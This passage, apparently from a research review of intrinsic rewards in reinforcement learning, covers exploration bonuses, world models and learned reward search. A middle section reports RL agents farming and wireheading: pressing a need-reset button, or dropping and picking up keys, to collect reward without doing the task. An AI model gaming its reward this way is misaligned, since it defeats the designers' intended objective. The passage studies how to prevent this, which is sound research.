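| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 9,719 |

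The first four games belong to a group of seven that earlier researchers classed as especially hard to explore. Even within this group, the large gains came only in Montezuma's Revenge. Over all 60 games, random network distillation did better than ε-greedy in 25, worse in 34 and the same in one, though many of the differences were small. Noisy networks did better than ε-greedy in 44.

Ali Taïga and colleagues found that the bonuses raised scores in a few games and lowered them by about as much in others, whether or not the games were hard to explore. The losses might have been acceptable if they had come in easy games and the gains in hard ones.

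Tuning on a game that demands so much exploration may have made the bonuses too large for other games, so the researchers retuned two of the methods on five other games, including Pong and Breakout. The best weight for pseudo-counts fell to a fifth of its former value, and the one for random network distillation stayed the same. Scores rose in the five games used for tuning, but the bonuses still helped little elsewhere. Five times as much play didn't help in the hard games either, except with random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge.

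### Does a better learner need the bonus?

Researchers had classed the seven games as hard because a DQN with ε-greedy exploration scored badly in them. Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration did much better in several of them, so part of the difficulty had come from the learning algorithm.

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that the way Rainbow replays past experience may make a bonus redundant. Suppose one stored step in 10,000 led to a rare reward. If the program replays that step 100 times as often as an average one, it makes up about 1% of training. A weaker learner might have to return to the same place many times to learn as much, and a novelty bonus would help by sending it back. The value of the bonus would then depend on the learner, as the optimal reward problem predicts. Something similar happened when people designing rewards by trial and error fitted them to one algorithm. Ali Taïga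 and colleagues didn't test their possible explanation by removing the replay method.

How well a bonus works may also depend on the rest of the program. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), notes that its agents used the bonus from random network distillation without the original method's other techniques, some of which had been critical to its success. The original agent used about ten times as many frames and scored about 3,000 points more on Montezuma's Revenge. No method tested with Rainbow scored above zero on Pitfall!, though Never Give Up later did with far more play. The Atari-wide test is therefore strong evidence against expecting these bonuses to help whatever learner they are added to, but weaker evidence about what a bonus can do in a program designed around it.

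### What counts as a different state?

Novelty and empowerment both depend on which observations the program treats as different. This makes it hard even to establish which intrinsic reward best describes human play.

Matusch and colleagues studied that question without training a new agent for every reward. They recorded seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and five of them in Minecraft, for a total of 2.1 billion steps. Some agents pursued the score, some pursued novelty or prediction error, and two acted at random or did nothing. The researchers then calculated input entropy, information gain and empowerment from each recording. Input entropy measures how widely and evenly an agent's observations are spread.

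They also measured how similar each agent was to human players, by dividing the number of different screens that both had seen by the number that either had seen. For example, if a person saw 100 screens, an agent saw 300 and they had 40 in common, the similarity would be 40/360, or about 0.11. These are the correlations over the 26 pairs of agent and game:

| Quantity | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
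|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Agents that saw a wide variety of screens thus resembled people more closely than agents with high scores did. Part of this link may come from how the two things were measured, because an agent that sees more screens has higher entropy and also more chances to match the screens a human saw. The similarity measure compares only which screens appeared and ignores what the player did there. It is also unclear what instructions the human players received. A correlation in old recordings also doesn't show how an agent would behave if it tried to maximise entropy.

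Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to eight by eight pixels with four levels of brightness to make the calculations manageable. On these images, the agent that acted at random in Minecraft had the highest input entropy and information gain. It could produce new images by turning the camera, even though it did little that a person would call exploring. The researchers expect that grouping similar views would have lowered its information gain.

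In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) described the game's state in terms closer to what a player notices. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 and over play Crafter, the simplified Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. A state consisted of the object in front of the player, the player's inventory and any gain in food, health or similar measures. Walking around did not by itself count as a change of state. Players who scored higher on entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain had no reliable link with success. Players could score high on information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions had no effect.

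Information gain therefore did well in one study and badly in the other. The studies describe states differently, but they also differ in how they calculate information gain and what they compare it with, so the description may not be the only cause. One of Lidayan and colleagues' agents is a clearer example of the description's effect. It was trained to maximise entropy but had less entropy by their measure than the other trained agents, probably because its training rewarded variety in its own internal representation, which didn't match variety in objects and inventories.

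Adults also outperformed the agents trained on intrinsic reward on all five measures of exploration. The agents needed more than 100 times as much play to reach similar levels. But more than half the adults and three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft before, so they already had some idea of which objects mattered.

Song and colleagues' reward can also fail in some games. It divides the screen into a four-by-four grid and estimates how much the agent controls in each cell. The method can fail when objects are very small or very large. It also fails when the agent can move the camera, because every cell then appears to be under its control. In games where the screen flashes after the player dies, the agent may learn to kill itself because the flash makes it appear to control the whole screen.

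### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards in one framework

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, varied both the intrinsic reward and the representation while keeping most of the learning program the same. They started from DreamerV3, which learns a world model (a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions) and then trains policies on sequences the model generates.

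The study tested 24 intrinsic rewards in three families. Nine "curiosity" rewards, including random network distillation and Never Give Up, were for prediction error, uncertainty, learning progress or novelty. Four "entropy" rewards were for visiting little-explored regions, and eleven "competency" rewards were for empowerment or distinguishable skills. The study also used three kinds of world model. One learned to reconstruct the current observation, one to predict a compressed version of the next observation, and one to match a compressed version of the current observation.

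During exploration, the intrinsic reward alone determined what the agent tried to do. It affected the world model only through the experience the agent collected. The researchers then tested how useful the resulting model was for particular tasks:

| Environment | Steps of exploration | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 25 simulated movement tasks, observed through joint readings | 1 million | Score before any practice at the task |
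| Two-legged walker, observed through joint readings or images | 1 million, in the standing task's environment | Standing, walking and running before practice; running after 200,000 steps of practice |
| Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, observed through images | 5 million | Score before practice and after 500,000 steps |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 1 million, in the kettle task's environment | Moving the kettle, using a light switch and sliding a cabinet door |

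For the test before practice, the program trained a task policy entirely inside the world model, using task rewards that another network had learned to predict. For the tests with practice, it kept the world model and stored experience but trained a new policy from scratch. This separates the model's value from that of a policy already trained to move.

#### Why curiosity led

Curiosity with a model that reconstructed observations did best overall. The researchers ranked all 24 rewards in six settings and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100. For each family, they then averaged the scores of the top four rewards that used the family's best world model. Curiosity averaged 83, entropy 65 and competency 53.

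One likely reason is that curiosity sends the agent towards things its model predicts badly, and the researchers evaluated rewards by the model they produced. Simple versions of curiosity often did as well as elaborate ones. Averaged over nine combinations of environment and world model, plain prediction error raised scores after practice by 17.7% of the task-trained agent's score, compared with 12.8% for a version that learned inverse-dynamics features. Keller and colleagues conclude that the world model's own features already gave the agent most of the information it needed to explore well.

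The ranking somewhat favors curiosity rewards because it uses only the top four of each type, which excludes five of the nine curiosity rewards but none of the four entropy rewards. One entropy reward, Proto-RL, had an average gain of 25.8% in the nine combinations, slightly more than the 23.8% for Never Give Up. The researchers also had to adapt every reward to work inside DreamerV3, so a poor result may reflect the adaptation.

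#### Why the best pairing varied

When the walker was trained from images, it benefited most from curiosity or entropy and a model that reconstructed those images, but when it was given joint readings, a model that only matched compressed observations could do very well. Joint readings already describe the body compactly, whereas a model given images has to infer the body's position and movement. In Craftax, competency rewards did better with the two models that didn't reconstruct images, although curiosity and entropy did best with the one that did.

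The best reward also depended on the measure. For the walker with joint readings, prediction error with inverse-dynamics features saved the most practice, while random network distillation gave the best score after a fixed amount of it. In Craftax, Never Give Up was best on both measures. After 500,000 steps of practice, the agent trained with it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up's separate records of recent and lifetime novelty made up for the world model's limited memory, a limit that matters when one achievement depends on several earlier ones.

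The effect of more imagined training also differed between tasks. It helped the walker with images both before and after practice. In Craftax, increasing it from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved scores before practice but made the agents adapt less well afterwards. Increasing it to 500,000 made adaptation much worse and didn't improve scores before practice any further. The policy had probably become too specialized in the parts of the game its model had already learned.

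#### Why success in movement didn't carry over to Craftax

In the movement tasks with joint readings, many of the rewards produced models that did as well before practice as an agent trained on the task. In Craftax, the best combination of rewards reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task, and many entropy and competency rewards that beat random exploration in the movement tasks did no better than random exploration.

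Image observations explain part of the weaker results in Craftax. The competency rewards also did much worse when the walker used images, probably because control is hard to estimate from such detailed observations. But curiosity and entropy still worked well for the walker with images, so their weaker results in Craftax must have another cause.

Keller and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the game. A simulated body obeys the same physics whether it is standing or running, so almost any varied movement provides data that improves the model for both. In Craftax, making a stone pickaxe requires gathering the right materials and using them in the right order. An agent can see many different landscapes without learning what happens at the later stages, so its model can't simulate those stages reliably.

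### Is a broad reward still worth having?

Exploration can be useful even when it doesn't produce the right behaviour straight away. If it builds a good world model, the agent can reuse that model for tasks nobody had in mind when choosing the reward. In the clearest example, experience from the standing environment also prepared the walker to walk and run.

Reuse matters because exploration takes many steps. In Craftax, the Never Give Up agent explored for 5 million steps and practised for 500,000, while an agent trained only on the task reached the same score after about 3.1 million. Exploring first was therefore slower for a single task. If the saving were the same for every task, exploring first would be faster for two tasks, taking 6 million steps in total compared with about 6.2 million. But Keller and colleagues tested only one task in Craftax, and they describe their efficiency estimates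 as rough.

Another argument is that any general learner needs something like curiosity. Keller and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, under certain formal assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, at least implicitly. To learn one, the agent needs informative experience, which it can get by seeking out what it can't yet predict. But the theorems only cover what a capable agent knows, which it could also have learned from recordings or by practising many tasks. They also give no reason to prefer one measure of curiosity over another.

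A designer can reduce the risk of picking the wrong reward by combining rewards based on different assumptions. In Matusch and colleagues' recordings, input entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95, so adding one to the other may change little. Empowerment was less closely related to both. Lidayan and colleagues found that entropy rose quickly and levelled off while empowerment kept rising, and suggest that entropy may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment later. Belikov also recommends combining complementary rewards.

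Building a world model still requires a guess, though a weaker one, about which parts of the world will matter. In the robot kitchen, the arm could open the microwave every time with a model produced using random network distillation. None of the 24 rewards prepared it to open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL helped it succeed with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

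## Can an agent satisfy its drives without doing the task?

An agent can collect intrinsic reward without doing its task by farming or by wireheading. Farming means repeating a rewarded event in the world. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites a soccer-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Wireheading means acting on the reward channel or its inputs. A robot rewarded for charging its battery is farming if it drains and recharges the battery all day, and wireheading if it tampers with the sensor that reports the charge.

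If an agent earns a fixed reward for every touch of the ball, its total reward has no upper limit, so enough touches can outweigh any task. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö propose testing agents on bounded, homeostatic objectives. The argument for these is that an agent benefits from having enough of something but not from having more, so it has less reason to do anything extreme. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such a limit keeps an agent on its task.

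### The limit on drive reduction

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward at each step is the fall in drive, D(h_t) − D(h_{t+1}), where h_t describes the agent's needs at step t. If D_t is short for D(h_t), the rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

When the rewards are added up without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. As Keramati and Gutkin observed, the total then depends only on where the agent starts and ends. The drive can't fall below 0, so the total can't exceed the starting drive, D₀.

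Discounting doesn't raise this limit. With discounting, an agent that gets hungry in order to eat again loses more reward than it gains, like the animal that made itself cold in order to warm up. The limit also applies to wireheading, because an agent that sets its own needs to zero has a drive of 0, which the formula already allows.

### Agents with a reset button

Metoyer used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. If the agent succeeds, it receives a task reward that falls from 1 towards 0.1 the longer it takes.

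The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door reduced the matching need to about 0. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent's reward was the task reward plus the fall in drive.

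MiniGrid has an action called "done" that normally does nothing in these tasks. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero, so pressing it at the start of an episode gave the agent a reward of 0.75. Each run trained a PPO agent for 2 million steps and counted as a success if the agent solved the task in at least 90% of episodes at the end. Some runs rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, a common option in PPO.

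| Task | Growth of each need per step | Advantages rescaled | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. With the reset, they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and a typical episode lasted more than 600 steps. In the table's first setting, an agent with no intrinsic reward solved 11 of 20 runs, so a drive the agent could satisfy by itself was worse than no drive.

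### Why the agents failed although solving paid more

An agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75. To find out what a successful agent could earn, Metoyer used a program to find the shortest solution to each of 200 layouts per task, then replayed those solutions with the needs switched on. With the reset available, the best successful route earned at least 1.462 on every DoorKey layout. On that route, the agent pressed the button once or twice and then continued to the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

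The best policy for this reward therefore does a little wireheading and also does the task. A better learner should reach the goal in Metoyer's tasks, where the agents failed because PPO did not learn that policy. In the corridor with the one-way door, however, the novelty bonus was so large that the empty corridor was worth more than the goal, so a better learner would go the wrong way more reliably.

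Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. An agent that acts at random presses the button on one step in seven, or about 91 times in a full episode. Pressing that often should keep its needs low and earn most of the available 0.75 before it has learned anything. Each press is also rewarded immediately, whereas the goal reward is rare, so the rewards from pressing may outweigh it in training. The training records fit this account. Half the DoorKey runs with a reset reached the goal within about 27,000 steps, and only one of the 80 never did. But of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only seven had learned the task to any real extent before getting worse.

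The final policies were still close to random, and the agents had not given up other actions for the button. They pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, which is less often than chance, and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster.

The limit on reward prevented some farming. When Metoyer gave a fixed reward for every event, with no limit and no rescaling, all 20 agents farmed, picking up objects about 297 times per episode. None did so with the drive-based reward under the same conditions. With rescaling, however, many DoorKey agents learned to drop the key and pick it up again. Nine of 20 farmed when needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 when they grew by 1/30. At a still faster rate, agents that farmed lost more than 1 unit of intrinsic reward per episode, because picking up the key met one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum.

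### Charging for the button

Metoyer then subtracted a cost for each press in DoorKey, with needs growing by 1/160 per step and advantages rescaled.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 |

A rough calculation suggests why a penalty of 0.1 was enough. Without a penalty, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps. In that time, three needs that start at zero grow to 0.1 each, which gives a drive of 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. A press then earns a reward of about 0.03, more than a penalty of 0.01 but less than a penalty of 0.1. On a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. At 0.01, that policy presses once and goes to the goal, while the PPO agents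 kept pressing and mostly failed.

This success contradicted Metoyer's prediction that only 3 of 20 runs would be solved at a cost of 0.1. Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of training, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One failed hypothesis was that farming would spread to KeyCorridor, where Metoyer expected 12 of 20 agents to farm at the fastest growth rate. None did, although agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training. Another was that agents farm because they get into the habit before they first find the goal. If so, starting them in the goal's room early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the change. A formula meant to predict farming from the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight on the intrinsic reward also failed.

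Metoyer expected growing needs to act as a time penalty and make agents learn faster, but agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step took a median of about 312,000 steps to solve DoorKey, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. The drive had helped by rewarding the key and the door, which Metoyer had picked by hand because the task required them. When the drive contained only the need for new views, agents solved the task in at most 11 of 20 runs, compared with 17 of 20 for an ordinary novelty bonus.

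These results come from two small gridworlds and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly fixed settings. Those settings included a small reward for keeping the policy random. This reward could matter a great deal because the failed policies were nearly random, but Metoyer didn't vary it. The button was also unusually easy to find, since a single action reset everything and was available at every step. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports that a reset action caused a similar collapse with a reward chosen by an automated search, but that test also used PPO.

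### Taking back a novelty bonus

Novelty bonuses can also lead agents away from their task, as with the noisy TV and the one-way door. They can even fail to encourage useful exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which every policy that maximises a count-based bonus skips an informative inspection. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several corrections that leave the best policy for the task unchanged.

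Forbes and colleagues give a simple case of farming in DoorKey, where the agent receives α/n for its nth visit to a cell in an episode. With α = 0.025, a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.995, waiting one step reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 1 − 0.995 = 0.005. But each step spent waiting in a new cell counts as another visit, so the agent receives 0.0125 for the first step, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00625 for the third. These rewards all exceed the loss, so the agent does best to wait three steps in each new cell.

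Their correction, Generalized Reward Matching, pays the bonus as usual and takes it back D steps later:

F′_t = F_t − F_{t−D} / γ^D

Here F_t is the original bonus at step t. Dividing by γ^D makes up for discounting. With γ = 0.99 and D = 10, an agent that receives a bonus of 0.1 loses about 0.111 ten steps later, which is worth 0.1 when discounted back to the step where it got the bonus. When the episode ends, the method subtracts any bonuses it hasn't yet cancelled. Every route then has a total discounted bonus of zero, so the best policy is the same as without the bonus. The bonus can still guide exploration for a while, because the agent takes time to learn about the later subtraction. The guarantee doesn't cover bonuses that depend on the agent's future actions, as most versions of empowerment do.

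In the DoorKey case above, agents with the plain bonus eventually took 62 steps per episode. With repayment after ten steps, they took 38 and needed about 1.2 million training steps instead of 6.1 million. Agents without a bonus hadn't learned the task after 10 million training steps.

*Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) examined how bonuses change an agent's behavior as well as its task score. The researchers trained PPO agents on five MiniGrid maps, with ten runs for each combination of map and bonus. One bonus depended on visit counts, one on how random the agent's policy was, and one on prediction error with inverse-dynamics features. On four of the maps, agents could usually learn the task without a bonus, so the researchers could compare where agents spent their time with and without one. Their divergence score is 0 if two agents divide their time among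 cells identically and 2 if they never visit the same cell. The table shows the divergence score before and after the correction.

| Map | Visit counts | Random policy | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.31 → 0.49 |
| Empty room | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.27 → 0.32 |
| Four rooms | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| Red and blue doors | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 0.55 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

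All the bonuses changed behaviour, and the correction brought it closer to that of the agent without a bonus in only 5 of 12 cases. Some changes helped. On the smaller DoorKey map, agents with the count bonus learned in every run, while agents without a bonus failed in two of ten. The bonuses did the clearest harm in the four rooms, where all three plain versions lowered the task reward, apparently by keeping agents busy exploring. Correcting the randomness bonus helped there. On the map with two doors, an agent with the plain randomness bonus went to the red door and ignored the blue one, while the corrected agent learned to open both, though it moved erratically.

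The correction can also make learning harder. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge, where it did worse than the plain bonus. A version that subtracted the bonuses only at the end of the episode never scored. The penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows with the delay, so with γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of about 2,300. Fading the bonus out during training worked well at first, but scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero.

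Their replacement, ADOPS, compares the agent's separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and adjusts the bonus only when it would change which actions look best for the task. All three versions scored higher than the plain bonus, but the paper reports a statistically significant improvement for only one. The guarantee depends on the value estimates becoming accurate, and they are poor early in training.

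None of these corrections addresses the failure Metoyer found. If the potential is minus the drive, potential-based shaping gives D(h_t) − γD(h_{t+1}), which differs from Metoyer's reward only by the factor γ. So the reward was already close to a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, but PPO still didn't learn that policy.

### Remove the shortcut, charge for it or pay once

Removing the shortcut worked best in Metoyer's experiments. At the slower growth rate, agents without the reset solved DoorKey in every run and averaged a 90% success rate over training. Agents with a penalty of 0.1 per press also solved it in every run, but averaged 60% because they learned more slowly. With a penalty of 1, the average was 82%.

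A designer can remove only the shortcuts they know about, and some shortcuts have legitimate uses. A robot has to be able to move its temperature sensor out of the sun, for example, but holding the sensor in the shade could also hide that its motors are overheating. Penalising the shortcut instead of removing it would let the robot use it when the benefit outweighs the penalty. But the program has to recognise each use to penalise it, and a penalty of 0.01 was too small in DoorKey. The right penalty also depends on how fast the needs grow, because that determines how much reward each press gives.

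Rewarding each event only once per episode removes the reason to drop the key and pick it up again. In Metoyer's first version, all ten agents dragged out their episodes instead of repeating events, but with a corrected version, all 20 solved DoorKey. Rewarding events only once lost little in this task, because growing needs hadn't made agents learn faster. The method suits subgoals such as finding a key better than recurring needs such as charging a battery, which a robot should meet every day. Metoyer didn't combine the method with the reset button. It would offer little protection against an agent that could erase the record of which events had already been rewarded.

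## Can a search find better drives than a designer?

Metoyer chose the needs in DoorKey by hand, how fast they grew, and which events relieved them. A computer can make these choices instead by trying many rewards and keeping the ones that lead agents to do the task well. Such searches have found rewards that match or beat general-purpose bonuses such as novelty, but a designer who knows which events matter in a task can still do better.

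A search for better drives has two loops. In the inner loop, an untrained agent learns from a candidate reward. In the outer loop, a program scores the agent by the designer's own measure, such as meals eaten, and changes the reward to raise that score. This is a way to solve the optimal reward problem by computer. Singh and colleagues used brute force, testing 54,000 rewards for the agent that opened boxes.

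Testing every possible reward soon becomes impossible. A reward with 12 adjustable numbers and 10 possible values for each has a trillion versions, and testing one version means training an agent from scratch, usually several times because chance affects the result. Later methods differ mainly in their rule for choosing which reward to try next.

### Evolving a reward

Genetic programming keeps a population of small programs, scores each one, and produces the next generation by randomly altering and recombining the best. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) applies this method to reward functions. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), a two-page paper, gives early results from the hunger and thirst game that Booth and colleagues later used to study human designers.

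In the simplest version, the evolving programs could use only whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They produced a better reward than brute force had found with the same information, because they could use any number rather than a few preset values. When the programs could also use the agent's coordinates, the search lagged behind the simplest version until about the tenth generation and then found a slightly better reward. Niekum also added two or four random numbers unrelated to the game, which slowed the search relatively little. Evolution could therefore pick out the useful inputs by itself, at least in one small grid.

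Each candidate reward needs at least one complete training run, and the outer loop receives only a score. A low score shows that the reward worked badly but not which part of it to change.

### Following the gradient

A gradient measures how much a result would change if a number changed slightly. When an agent learns by a known formula, a program can calculate how a small change in the reward would have altered the agent, and how that would have altered its task reward. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh used this idea in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, θ′ for the same numbers after one learning step, and η for the numbers that determine the intrinsic reward, then

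effect of η on task reward = (effect of θ′ on task reward) × (effect of η on θ′)

Suppose an agent chooses once between turning left, which earns nothing, and turning right, which earns a task reward of 1. It turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the probability is 0.5. It also receives an intrinsic reward of η for turning right, which starts at 0. In one episode, the agent turns right. With a step size of 0.4, the update goes as follows:

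| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Update the policy | θ′ = 0 + 0.4 × (1 + η) × 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Find the effect of η on θ′ | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Estimate the effect of θ′ on task reward | 1 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Multiply the two effects | 0.2 × 0.495 | 0.099 |

In the first two rows, 0.5 is how fast the logarithm of the probability of turning right rises with θ. The new policy turns right 55% of the time, which gives the 0.55 and 0.45 in the third row. Dividing by 0.5 corrects for the episode having come from the old policy, which turned right half the time. If the step size for the reward is 1, η rises from 0 to 0.099. The next time the agent turns right, it receives a reward of 1.099 and learns a little faster.

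If the agent had turned left, the task reward would have been 0 and η would not have changed. In the eleven-cell corridor, η would likewise stay the same until the agent happened to reach the far end. The method can make better use of task rewards the agent already finds, but it can't by itself replace a novelty bonus when the agent finds none.

Zheng, Oh and Singh added the method to A2C, a learning program related to PPO, and tested it on 15 Atari games. It raised the score in all 15, and in nine the gain was more than 10% of the human benchmark. However, they tried several settings of the intrinsic reward for each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. In a second test, simulated robots received their task reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward improved on PPO for four of the five robots and made the four-legged one worse. For three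 of the five, agents did about as well when they learned from the intrinsic reward alone, so the intrinsic reward had come to contain much of the information in the task reward.

The method accounts for only the effect of a single learning step, so it ignores the benefits of exploration that appear a hundred episodes later. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) points out that gradients also require a reward made of continuous numbers. A program with "if" statements can't be adjusted in small continuous steps. The paper instead trains a separate model to propose whole reward programs and makes successful proposals more likely. This works for any program, but its estimates are noisier.

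### Searching for a curiosity program

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched for the form of the reward as well as its numerical parameters. They wrote a small programming language with building blocks such as neural networks, lists of recent observations and comparisons with the nearest stored example. The language can express random network distillation, disagreement, and prediction error with inverse-dynamics features. They limited programs to seven operations and removed duplicates and programs that couldn't work, which left about 52,000 candidates.

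To score a program, the researchers trained a PPO agent with it in a small room and counted how many different cells the agent visited during its life. A simple model predicted each program's score from the operations it contained, so the search could test promising ones first. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the real scores, but the researchers estimated that testing half the programs would still find 88% of the best 1%. The search took the equivalent of 13 days on one graphics processor.

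The best program used five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the state the agent has just reached. The reward grows with the difference between that prediction and the network's prediction from the previous state. A single state is often not enough to determine which action led to it, so the network mostly learns what the agent tends to do. The agent therefore earns reward for moving between places where it behaves differently. Of the 16 best programs, 13 were versions of this idea. The researchers hadn't seen it proposed before and suspect that people thought it too simple to work.

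They used a second search, in a game about landing a spacecraft, to find how to combine the intrinsic reward i with the task reward r:

combined reward = [ (1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r ] / (1 + i)

Here t is the agent's age in steps and T is its lifespan. With i = 0.1 and r = 1, the combined reward is 0.1 at birth, 0.51 halfway through life and 0.92 at the end. The reward found by the search resembles Barto and Şimşek's suggestion that an agent explore out of curiosity early in life and work on its task later.

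Alet and colleagues then tested the 16 best programs on two simulated robots that differed greatly from the agent in the room. These are the likely ranges for the average reward per episode:

| Intrinsic reward | Four-legged robot | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Designed by researchers | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

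The programs from the search clearly beat constant and random rewards and did about as well as the three published methods. They also matched those methods at landing the spacecraft and beat them at swinging up a two-part pendulum. Each program had only two runs on each robot, so small differences would be hard to detect. The transfer is still striking for programs chosen in a single room, particularly since hand-designed bonuses tuned on Montezuma's Revenge helped so little in other Atari games.

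### What a reward can learn over many lifetimes

The 2018 method learns a reward for one agent on one task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes a single reward trained over many lifetimes. Each lifetime starts with an untrained agent and a new task from the same family, and lasts for hundreds of episodes. The agent learns only from the intrinsic reward, while the outer loop adjusts that reward to increase the total task reward over the lifetime.

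Their reward is a recurrent neural network, which has a memory and receives everything that has happened in the agent's life so far. It can therefore give a large reward for the first visit to a room and none for the tenth. Calculating a gradient through a whole life would take too much computation, so the program traces the reward's effect through a limited number of learning steps. A second network estimates how much task reward the rest of the life will bring.

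The researchers tested this in four small gridworlds. In the first, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout the agent's lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to return straight to it in every later episode. Count-based and prediction-error bonuses also encouraged exploration, but continued to do so after the agent had found the goal. Novelty was not built into the search, but rewarding it was useful because the goal could be anywhere.

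The second world had three objects, whose values stayed fixed throughout an agent's life. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always chose C would average 0.25 per episode, while one that knew which of A and C was better would average about 0.40. Trying A once is therefore worthwhile in a long life, even though its value may be as low as −1. The learned reward discouraged B from the start and led agents to try A and C in the first two episodes, then stick with the better one.

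In the third world, the agent needed a key to open boxes containing the rewards. The learned reward encouraged agents to fetch the key first, whereas agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box. In the fourth, the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's usual choice. This made the agent's behaviour more random, so it adapted faster to the swap.

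The reward did much worse when the researchers removed its access to the agent's history. It also did worse in three of the four worlds when they trained it to improve single episodes instead of whole lives, because an episode spent trying out a bad object then counted only as a loss.

#### Why the rewards transferred when policies didn't

A designer can give an agent a policy already trained on many related tasks, instead of a reward. Zheng and colleagues compared their learned reward with two methods of this kind, MAML and RL². MAML trains a starting policy that can adapt to a new task in a few learning steps. RL² trains a policy with a memory, which adapts by remembering what has happened. Under unchanged conditions, RL² did better than the learned reward because its agent already knew how to get around, while the agent given the learned reward had to start from scratch.

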